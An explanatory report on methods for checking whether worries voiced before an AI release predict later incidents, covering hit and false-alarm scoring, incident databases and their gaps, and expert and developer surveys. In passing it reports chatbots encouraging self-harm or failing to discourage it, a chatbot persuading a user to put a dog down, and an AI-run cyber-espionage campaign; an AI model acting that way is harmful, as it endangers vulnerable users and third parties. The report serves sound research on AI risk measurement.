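# Do the worries people voice before an AI system is released predict the harms that follow?

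## How a worry can be checked against later harm

Before a company or public body puts an AI system into use, it often asks people what could go wrong. These people may be its own engineers, outside specialists, future users, or others whom the system's decisions will affect. Stakeholder elicitation is any organised exercise of this kind. A worry is a harm that someone names as possible or important before it occurs. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. Several public databases collect incidents, mostly from press reports, so they over-represent the kinds that journalists notice. One might check whether worries predicted later harm by comparing a list of worries with a list of incidents.

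The language model GPT-2 shows why it is hard to check a worry against later harm. OpenAI published the model in stages during 2019, smaller versions first, because it was worried about misuse. The company explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that staging left time between versions to analyse risks and benefits. When OpenAI released the largest version that November, nine months into the process, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its research partners had meanwhile shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse a model of that quality, misuse was still to come, the slow release discouraged it, or it happened out of OpenAI's sight (the company conceded that it could not be aware of all threats). The list of known incidents would look the same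 in each case, so it can't settle whether the worry was mistaken.

### What people say when someone asks them

Organisers collect worries in at least seven ways, and the answers do not all mean the same thing.

| Method | What participants do | What an answer usually expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Discuss a planned system together and write down harms | Possibility |
| Survey | Answer set questions alone | Possibility or importance, depending on the wording |
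| Expert vote | Pick a few risks from a list | Importance |
| Delphi panel | Rate risks anonymously over several rounds, seeing the group's answers in between | Likelihood, severity or importance |
| Public consultation | Send comments on a draft plan or rule | Importance to the sender |
| Impact assessment | Fill in a form on affected groups, harms and safeguards | Possibility, often with a rough grade for likelihood |
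| Red-team comments | Attack the system before release and report what worked | Possibility, backed by a demonstration |

Whether a worry can be checked against later harm depends more on the wording of the question than on its format. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, gave 251 students short invented scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring. The students marked which harms the system might impose on a patient, an applicant, a developer or an institution, choosing up to two per question. Because the question was about what might happen, a student who ticked "privacy violation" was saying that one was possible, not predicting how many hospitals would suffer one.

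In their Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a much more demanding question. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk. For each type they knew well, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. In principle, someone can score these likelihood forecasts. The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, as in an ordinary expert vote.

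Other exercises don't ask for forecasts. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the role of the company's advisory council on mental health as giving advice, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. It would be odd to grade these advisers as if they had been asked for probabilities.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Meteorologists have scored yes-or-no forecasts for more than a century, and their method carries over. Each kind of harm falls into one of four cells:

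| | Harm occurred | Harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone named it** | a (hit) | b (false alarm) |
| **Nobody named it** | c (miss) | d |

Two fractions follow from the table.

Coverage = a / (a + c), the share of the harms that occurred which someone had named.

Precision = a / (a + b), the share of the named harms which then occurred.

Training slides by the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) give both formulas, under the names "hit rate" and "fraction of hits". Computer scientists call coverage "recall".

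A forecasting tutorial, 4IWVM (2009), gives an example table for tornadoes. Forecasters predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 30 occurred, and another 20 occurred without a forecast. Coverage is therefore 30/50, or 60%, and precision is 30/100, or 30%. On a further 2,680 occasions, counted in cell d, there was neither a forecast nor a tornado. If those count as successes, the forecasters were right 97% of the time, but a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98% of the time. Coverage and precision avoid this problem because neither uses cell d. They can therefore be used to study AI harms, where d is usually unknowable because nobody keeps a list of the harms that no one thought of and that never happened.

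In an invented example, a city housing office plans a chatbot for tenants and holds a workshop where participants name 10 harms. In the first year, 8 kinds of harm occur, 5 of which were on the workshop's list. This gives 5 hits, 3 misses and 5 false alarms. Coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%, and precision is 5/10, or 50%.

Neither number means much without the other. According to the tornado tutorial, forecasters can raise their hit rate simply by forecasting more often. Similarly, a workshop group that writes down every harm it can think of will miss very little. In tests of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps developers think of harms, people building AI applications came up with significantly more harms than they did with existing resources, and the quality of the harms stayed about the same. Longer lists should improve coverage, but the experiment did not follow the applications into use, so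 it does not show whether the additional harms would have been hits or false alarms.

Organisers can also lower coverage without noticing. Tantalaki and colleagues kept a harm in their main results if at least half of the student annotators had chosen it. If no harm reached half, they kept the most popular ones. An unusual harm that only one student foresaw would drop out of those results, and a later comparison would count it as a miss. The researchers also left harms to society at large out of the options, because these are hard to trace to a single design decision. The survey therefore could not have recorded a correct prediction of such a harm, even if many students had one in mind.

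It is probably too much to expect a workshop to foresee every harm. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that some side effects in medicine are nearly impossible to anticipate because they arise from complex interactions at the point of use. Doctors learned from reports filed after the rollout that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause heart inflammation in young males. AI workshops will miss some harms for the same reason, and it would be unfair to blame the participants for those.

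### Broad categories flatter everyone

To count a hit, someone has to decide that a worry and an incident are about the same thing. Usually a researcher sorts both into categories and looks for matches, so the result depends heavily on how broad the categories are. Here are the housing office's 13 harms again, sorted into four categories.

| Class | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
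| False information | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unfair treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of human contact | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participants named at least one harm in every class, and at least one harm occurred in every class. Scored by class, coverage therefore rises from 62.5% to 100%, and so does precision, although the participants foresaw nothing new. Suppose two harms occurred in the class "loss of human contact". Tenants could no longer reach a clerk, which participants had predicted, and the chatbot sent a suicidal tenant a standard reply about rent arrears, which they had not. Scoring by class counts the second harm as predicted, even though a developer who read the workshop's list would have had no reason to guard against it.

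Grouping harms into broad classes hides most of the workshop's advantage over blind guessing. If a checklist has 24 possible harms, including these 13, someone who picks 10 at random will on average pick 10 × 8/24, or 3.3, of the 8 that occur. That is a coverage of 42%, about 21 percentage points below the workshop's. If the 24 harms are grouped into four classes of six, the probability that all 10 random picks miss a given class is C(18,10)/C(24,10), or about 2%. Blind guessing therefore covers 98% of the classes on average, which reduces the workshop's lead to two points.

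Several studies sort harms with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published frameworks. Saeri and colleagues report that it groups 1,725 documented risks into 7 domains and 24 types, or roughly 70 risks per type. They acknowledge that a single type can cover very different risks. Their type for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone individuals misusing off-the-shelf tools. Using the same categories makes studies comparable and, because the number of types is fixed, lets researchers fill in cell d. But a match at the level of 7 domains is very weak evidence of foresight, because such broad categories inflate the number of matches. Researchers who compared company filings with incidents have measured this inflation in real data.

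### The right weight

Coverage counts a harm fully even if only one participant mentioned it in passing. A stricter test compares weights, meaning the share of attention each kind of harm receives. Suppose the housing workshop produced 60 notes, 24 of them on privacy (40%) and 3 on loss of human contact (5%). The office then logs 50 incidents, of which 5 concern privacy (10%) and 20 concern loss of human contact (40%). The workshop named both kinds of harm, but anyone who had planned staffing by its notes would have assigned too many people to privacy and too few to loss of human contact.

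The participants may have misjudged the risks, but there are two other explanations to rule out first. One is exposure, or how much a system is used. If the 20 contact incidents came from 100,000 conversations and the 5 privacy incidents from 500 uploaded documents, then a privacy harm was 50 times as likely per use. The raw counts don't show this, and incident databases rarely contain the usage figures needed to correct for it.

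The other explanation is that the participants were rating importance, not frequency. Suppose a wrong payment deadline is 90% likely within a year and costs a tenant €50, while a leak of the full tenant register is 2% likely and would cost €500,000. The expected losses are €45 and €10,000. A participant who ranks the leak first has judged well, even though the incident log will show no leak in 49 years out of 50. Importance ratings combine likelihood with severity, and often with a view about who deserves protection or what the organiser is neglecting, so incident counts can't show them to be wrong.

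When researchers have asked people to judge AI harms in more than one way, the results have differed. In *Particip-AI* (2024), members of the public described how AI uses they had chosen might do harm. About a third of the answers mentioned economic harm, both for misuse and for poor performance, but participants rated its impact comparatively low. So how often people mention a harm is a poor guide to how important they find it. Among the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI ranked 8th of 24 in the vote on top concerns and 20th by expected severity. The researchers suggest that experts voting outside their own field may have gone by what was salient, or that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about. Either way, a study that compared this panel's answers with incident data could reach quite different conclusions depending on which ranking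 it used.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that matches a planned product with past incidents. The tool scores each match separately for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and users can correct the scores. Later incidents could confirm only the likelihood score.

### Agreement and prediction

Coverage is evidence of prediction only if people voice their worries before the incidents become known. Suppose the housing office holds its workshop in December, after all 50 incidents, and participants name 7 of the 8 kinds of harm, a coverage of 87.5%. They may have read about the incidents in the local paper or suffered them in person, so their score is no evidence that they could have predicted the harms. It shows how closely their picture of the chatbot's harms matches the log, which can be useful, for instance if tenants keep describing a harm that the log lacks.

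In most comparisons of AI worries with AI incidents, researchers survey people after the incidents have been recorded in a database, so the results can't show that the worries predicted those incidents. Press coverage makes the problem worse. If the incidents in the database and the respondents' opinions both come from the news, the two will match to some extent even when both are far from the truth.

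A survey conducted before the incidents is better but not quite enough, because some harms are easy to predict. By 2026 it took no foresight to say that a new chatbot would state falsehoods, since earlier ones had done so for years. A fair test would compare the worries with a simple forecast, such as the previous year's incident list unchanged, and give credit only for the improvement. It would also fix the categories and the observation period in advance. Otherwise the researcher can choose when to stop looking, and a worry that counts as a false alarm after one year can count as a hit after three.

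RiskLens matches this design in its timing. Tang and colleagues trained their matching model on products and incidents from May 2023 to October 2024, then tried it on products from the following twenty months. The incidents it suggested won 85.3% of comparisons with those from a generic baseline. A language model judged which list of incidents was more useful, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements against human ones. The study did not test whether the later products went on to cause similar harm. The result is therefore evidence that the tool still finds relevant cases for newer products, but not that it predicts what those products will do.

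The Delphi panel's forecasts, by contrast, concern the future and run to September 2030. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and gave the other six at least 5%. The expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level is therefore at least 2.1 (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05). Readers can compare that number with the actual count in 2030, but only roughly. Catastrophes in different categories are probably correlated, as Saeri and colleagues note, so a count of zero or six would be less surprising than the average suggests. They also describe the figures as summaries of belief among specialists who have no track record as forecasters.

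### When a warning works

People usually voice worries in the hope that somebody will act on them. When somebody does, even a dated list of likelihoods, scored in narrow categories, can make a good warning look wrong. Suppose a harm has a 40% chance of occurring. A tester warns the developer, the developer fixes the fault, and the chance falls to 5%. In 95 cases out of 100 the harm doesn't occur, and the warning is counted as a false alarm. The table shows the expected results of 100 such warnings.

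| Situation | Harms per 100 systems | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| 40% risk, developers ignore the warning | 40 | 40% |
| 40% risk, developers fix the fault | 5 | 5% |
| 5% risk all along, developers do nothing | 5 | 5% |

Warnings that developers heed look eight times worse as predictions than the same warnings ignored, even though heeding them prevented 35 harms. In the incident record, they are also indistinguishable from warnings about a risk that was small from the beginning.

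Checking a warning that developers acted on requires a comparison group of systems that had the same initial risk but did not get the fix. If a sound warning means a 40% risk of harm without the fix and a 5% risk with it, and an unsound one means a 5% risk either way, then with 20 systems randomly assigned to each group, one would expect about 8 harms without the fix and 1 with it if the warning was sound, and about 1 in each group if it was not. A company could sometimes approximate this by giving the fix to half of its users first, but for a grave harm it would be wrong to hold the fix back. Using systems whose developers ignored similar warnings as the comparison group is likely to mislead, because developers tend to act on the warnings that look most serious. If the unfixed systems had only a 15% risk to begin with, the comparison would suggest that the fix prevented 10 harms per 100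 systems when it actually prevented 35. Measuring the effect of the warning itself would require another group in which nobody gave a warning, because some developers would have found the fault anyway.

Worries about a feature can't be checked against later harm while the feature remains unreleased. In October 2025, OpenAI announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with verified adults. At a meeting in January 2026, members of the company's well-being council warned that users could become emotionally attached to the chatbot and that minors might gain access, according to NDTV, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely in March, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported, and in September there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The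 absence of incidents therefore doesn't make the council's warnings false alarms, but they can't safely be counted as harms prevented either, because OpenAI might have shelved the plan without them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the model's output and that some investors saw little profit in the feature.

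Such cases are best left out of the precision figure and reported separately. The same applies when a company withholds a whole model, because the worry can't be tested without public use. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Cancelled products can also make the records misleading. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs its own monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Before any release of the adult mode, it created an entry titled *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), because the feature could plausibly lead to harm. This is a legitimate use of the hazard category, but a researcher who counted hazards together with incidents would take the entry as confirming the council's worry, when the entry exists only because people had voiced that worry.

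Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities, one if nobody acts and one if somebody does. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for both. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% under business as usual and at 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. If governments and companies do act, only the second figure can be checked against what happens, and only loosely, because the survey left each expert to imagine what the mitigations were.

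Testing the mechanism behind a worry provides some evidence even when the harm could not have occurred. The council's concern about minors depended on OpenAI's age-prediction system failing. NDTV reported that in the company's tests, the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time.

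## What AI incident records contain and leave out

A worry can count as a correct prediction only if somebody recorded the harm. Researchers who study AI harms mostly rely on three public collections, all of which depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a volunteer-edited archive. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a similar repository whose staff also review entries by hand. The OECD's monitor collects its material automatically, and it had an entry for ChatGPT's adult mode before any release.

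### How an event becomes an entry

Most harms from AI probably never reach a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through first. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get it to a person who reports it. The database's editors or software then have to pick up the report, and the event has to fit their definition of an incident.

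An incident must pass all six filters to reach the database, so the losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an unfair credit score has a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would then reach the database (0.9⁶), but only 1.6% of the unfair scores (0.5⁶). If both harms were equally common, the database would contain about 34 crashes for every unfair score.

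Anyone can submit a source to the AIID, usually a news article. An editor checks whether the database already covers the event. If it does, the editor adds the source to the existing entry, along with any later reports of a lawsuit or recall. If it doesn't, the editor applies the five-part test in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The test requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the account. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the event passes, they write a short neutral summary and tag the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever suffered the harm.

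Editors of AI incident records don't investigate whether the allegations in them are true, so an entry may rest on a plaintiff's claims. A researcher who counts that entry as a harm that occurred is assuming the claims are true.

A small group of people makes most of the submissions to the AIID. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them (84%), an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit what they come across in their own reading, though some also use searches and alerts.

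The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses a language model to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It processes the news in four-day windows, so an article about the same event a week later can produce a second entry. It also lets through articles that describe a general pattern rather than a particular event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three cases remained.

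These differences in method explain much of the difference in size. In mid-2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents. The AIID is growing quickly. It had just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and by late 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* was classifying 1,600.

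The most widely quoted growth figures also come from the AIID. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Index's 2023 figure as 149, so the count rose by about 55% in each of the next two years. These totals are provisional because editors keep adding older events. The OECD monitor logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID had for all of 2025.

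### What the entries describe

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC that involved generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups who suffered them, and every failure that contributed.

In 301 incidents, the failure was in how someone used the system. Of these, 198 involved malicious use, such as faking a voice to commit fraud or making sexual images of a real person. Another 80 involved people who used AI where others expected human work. Failures of development accounted for 118 incidents, 56 of which involved false statements by the model. One of the public surveys discussed later in the report took its list of failures from this study.

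Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. Harms to autonomy, which were mostly impersonation, affected someone other than the user in all but one case. If the records are roughly right, a workshop that invites only future users leaves out most of the people who later get hurt.

By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI found that most harm fell on the person using the system and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because the victim of a deepfake is someone other than the user. But the earlier team used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand, so the method may explain some of the difference.

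*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used AIID entries to identify six ways harm arises. Three are intentional, which are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed. Integration harm is probably the hardest of the six for a developer to foresee, because it depends on the setting. People who work or live in that setting may be better able to foresee it.

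Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents in which a child was harmed or plausibly could have been, and assigned each one a main failure. In 779 incidents, the failure was in how people had deployed, designed or governed the system, for instance by putting a chatbot that discussed adult topics into an app used by many 13-year-olds. Misuse and abuse accounted for 297 incidents and technical failures of the model for 196. The most common harms to individual children were sexualised depiction (316) and sexual exploitation (131), followed by compulsive use (79) and self-harm (69).

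Malicious use is the main failure in only 17% of the incidents Jiao and colleagues studied, compared with 40% of those Li and colleagues studied. This is partly because Jiao and colleagues allowed only one failure per incident and included older technology such as voice assistants and recommendation feeds. They also took 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, which Li and colleagues avoided because nobody checks its entries by hand.

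The totals are less certain than they look because Jiao's two coders disagreed about how to classify some incidents. Before they settled their differences, their agreement scored 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Firm conclusions usually require at least 0.80. The coders disagreed most about cases such as whether a system broke the norms of its setting or broke a rule. Norm-breaking and rule-breaking are the largest and third-largest failure types in the study, with 398 and 227 incidents.

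The way researchers code an incident can hide a correct prediction. In one of their examples, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life, and the emotional dependence that came before it only as a design failure. If a parent had warned about dependence, a researcher comparing that warning with the list of harms would find no match, even though the parent had described what went wrong.

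The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to sort the whole AI Incident Database (AIID) into the 7 domains and 24 types in its risk repository. The AIID publishes the counts for an older set of 988 incidents, shown below.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
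| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human–computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm | 40 at most | 4% |

The mix of incidents has changed since. In a later version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. More than three quarters of the malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, a category that includes sexual deepfakes. Malicious actors are still the largest domain in the initiative's current figures, followed by system failures. Reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, according to TIME, while human–computer interaction incidents, such as delusions linked to chatbot use, became more common.

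A comparison of weights therefore depends heavily on the year the incidents come from. If workshop participants gave 30% of their attention to misuse, they would match the older set of incidents almost exactly, but would appear to have underrated misuse by nearly half compared with the incidents of 2025.

### How gaps in the records distort a comparison

Missing records affect coverage and precision differently. If someone named a harm and it happened but nobody recorded it, the worry counts as a false alarm, so precision falls. If nobody named or recorded the harm, it isn't counted as a miss, so coverage rises.

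Suppose a workshop names 10 harms and 12 kinds of harm follow, 7 of them from the list. True coverage is 7/12, or 58%, and true precision is 7/10, or 70%. Suppose also that the press reports 5 of the 7 harms the workshop named but only 1 of the 5 it didn't, because journalists and participants tend to overlook the same things. Measured from press reports, coverage is 5/6, or 83%, and precision is 5/10, or 50%. The participants then seem better at spotting harms than they were, and more alarmist. If the press had reported the same share of both groups, measured coverage would have been about right and only precision would have been too low.

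Press interest is the most obvious cause of such gaps. Li and colleagues expect the databases to overrepresent sensational, easily understood events, such as deepfakes of famous people, and to underrepresent problems in data collection or safety engineering that companies find internally and don't have to publish. The records will therefore tend to make worries about deepfakes look well founded and an engineer's worry about poorly cleaned data look like a false alarm.

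Language and company size also affect which incidents are recorded. Stanford HAI describes the AIID's coverage as skewed towards English-language media and highly visible incidents, and Atherton and McGregor say it is also skewed towards wealthy countries and prominent companies. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No one affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. If residents had warned of this harm in a consultation, the databases would contain no evidence that they were right.

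The definitions of an incident also exclude slow harms. AIAAIC looks for a "sudden" event, and AIID editors must be able to say what happened to whom. A study that finds a statistical disparity but no identifiable event is normally filed as an "issue", separate from the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* likewise rates single incidents, so it can't capture job losses that build up over many events. In one version of the tracker, the initiative found at most three incidents a year in the entire socioeconomic and environmental domain.

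By contrast, about a third of the answers from members of the public in *Particip-AI* mentioned economic harm. Some of those answers may concern individual financial losses, which the databases do record. But the databases could hardly have recorded harm to the economy as a whole, even if it had occurred, so comparing the two shares directly would make the public seem far too worried about the economy.

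Harms at work can go unreported, and those that become public can still be lost when researchers code the incidents. Employees who use AI without permission tend to hide it, as Li and colleagues point out, and employers rarely publicise what goes wrong. When an incident involved more than two harms, Li and colleagues recorded only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by how many people were affected. An employee's stress would therefore be left out in favour of harm to the public. They also describe magazines whose editors had to close submissions because they received so many machine-written stories. This was a workload problem for the editors, but Li and colleagues coded it as "overburdening ecosystems". Workers' worries about their own jobs will therefore probably look less accurate than they were.

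Incident databases can miscount repeated harms. AIID editors can file a new event as a "variant" of an old one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. They can also treat a coordinated campaign with many victims as a single incident. This saves work, but a harm that happens every day may count no more than one that happened once. People who worry about a routine harm will then seem to overestimate its importance. The OECD monitor often overcounts instead, because a story that stays in the news can produce several entries.

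A few coding rules make worries look more predictive than they are. Where a report didn't say whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was. Jiao and colleagues flagged similar cases. Assuming the worst is reasonable for mapping risks, but in a test of predictions it counts some worries as correct when the harm may not have happened.

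The AIID's rule on near misses also affects which prevented harms it records. An event qualifies as an incident if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the built-in safeguard worked. If a tester's warning had led to that safeguard, there would be no recorded incident to support the warning.

### Why a rising count doesn't mean rising risk

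Even a complete list of incidents would not show how dangerous a system is. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three quantities:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The number of recorded incidents can rise because more people are using a system, because each use has become more dangerous, or because reporters have become more interested. Any of these could explain the rise from 233 to 362 incidents in the AI Index.

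Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for one harm. They asked in how many conversations an American user had sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot had encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
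| All such conversations (estimate of exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Incidents increased sixfold and harm rose by about two thirds, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. On these figures, someone who warned in 2023 that more people in crisis would get harmful replies was right, but someone who warned that chatbots would handle such conversations worse was wrong. The AIID count would appear to support both warnings.

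The estimates are rough, however, and depend heavily on data from one company. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published test results, from which the researchers inferred that ChatGPT gave an undesirable response about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in the next two months, and 8% from October. They applied both sets of figures to every chatbot in the United States, although OpenAI's competitors had published nothing comparable. The falling risk in the table therefore comes from OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations. The decline may not hold for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and central to several lawsuits.

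Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this. When they simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the runs showed growing exposure with less harm per use, 10% showed harm per use rising, and 32% showed no clear trend. They recommend giving no estimate for a quantity whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

The rate of deliberate harm is often impossible to calculate because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported. The researchers could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and could classify it for fraud with cloned voices only by using a weak substitute for the number of people targeted. Fraud and manipulation make up most of the largest domain in MIT's tracker, so nobody can say whether the risk per attempt is rising for the kind of harm with the most entries.

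### Records outside the databases

Developers hold conversation logs that journalists can't see. OpenAI's figure on suicidal users came from monitoring these logs and couldn't have been compiled from news stories. OpenAI also publishes periodic reports on malicious uses of its models, and in November 2025 Anthropic described a cyber-espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out. Such reports can confirm worries about misuse that news stories missed, but a harm's absence from them doesn't show that the worry was unfounded, because the company decides what to look for and what to publish. Later, this report compares incidents with the risks that companies had listed in their own documents and financial filings.

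Surveys of organisations depend less on press coverage. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in 2024. But among organisations that reported incidents, the proportion with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Many of these events were probably too small or too embarrassing to become news. However, the survey relied on business leaders, who may not hear about harms to their staff or customers, and it didn't cover China.

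Users also leave records of their own. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had posted in an online community. The researchers found six categories of harm, including verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, and breaches of trust within the relationship. Few of these exchanges would meet the AIID's definition of an incident, but they resemble what people describe when asked about companion chatbots. Because people choose which conversations to post, the excerpts show that a harm occurs but not how often.

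Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and platform data instead of incident reports for harms that are very common or very private. A survey would also supply the denominator that incident reports lack, because it includes people who were not harmed.

### Before-and-after records under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could eventually provide records of both the worries before use and the harms after it for the same system. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms those groups may suffer, and what they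 will do if those harms occur. Each assessment is therefore a dated list of worries about a particular system, with a rough indication of how much the organisation intends to use it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the reports should overlap with the fundamental rights assessments made before deployment.

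The organisation that uses the system writes the assessment, but the company that supplies it is mainly responsible for reporting incidents, so someone would have to match the assessments to the reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act gives nobody a mandate to pool the incident reports or share them with the public, and its definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. A worry that came true in a mild form would go unreported and look like a false alarm. California's law, and New York's from 2027, are narrower still. They apply to a handful of developers, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require the reports to be published.

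The European records also won't be available for some time. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A study that followed the first compulsory assessments for a year therefore could not be finished before December 2028.

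## Practitioner surveys and expert votes compared with incidents

Until the European records exist, anyone comparing worries with harms has to ask people about AI risks in general and compare their answers with a public database of incidents. The data to do this exist for software developers, security specialists and experts on AI risk. All three groups ranked the risks in quite a different order from the incident counts. These comparisons measure agreement rather than prediction, because nobody followed a particular system from the worry to the outcome.

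### Developers and the AI Incident Database

Many developers build AI products on a model that another organisation has already trained, often after training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of these developers about their worries, for about an hour each. They recruited most of them through Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The interviewers asked open questions about "AI safety", and the developers mostly answered with concrete faults such as invented facts, leaked data and offensive replies. When someone brought up carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewers steered the conversation back to direct technical failures, so the study doesn't show how much developers worry about either.

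The researchers sorted the answers into eight concerns. In a survey, 86 people who had built AI software then rated how important it was to address each one, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). Two researchers also labeled each of the 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of January 13, 2025 with one or more of the eight concerns. In trial rounds, their agreement reached 0.71 out of 1.

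| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Importance score | Incidents | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data leakage and privacy breaches | 8 | 4.55 | 18 | 2.1% |
| Faults in pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Unsafe data management | 4 | 4.35 | 27 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 440 | 50.3% |
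| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 | 30.9% |

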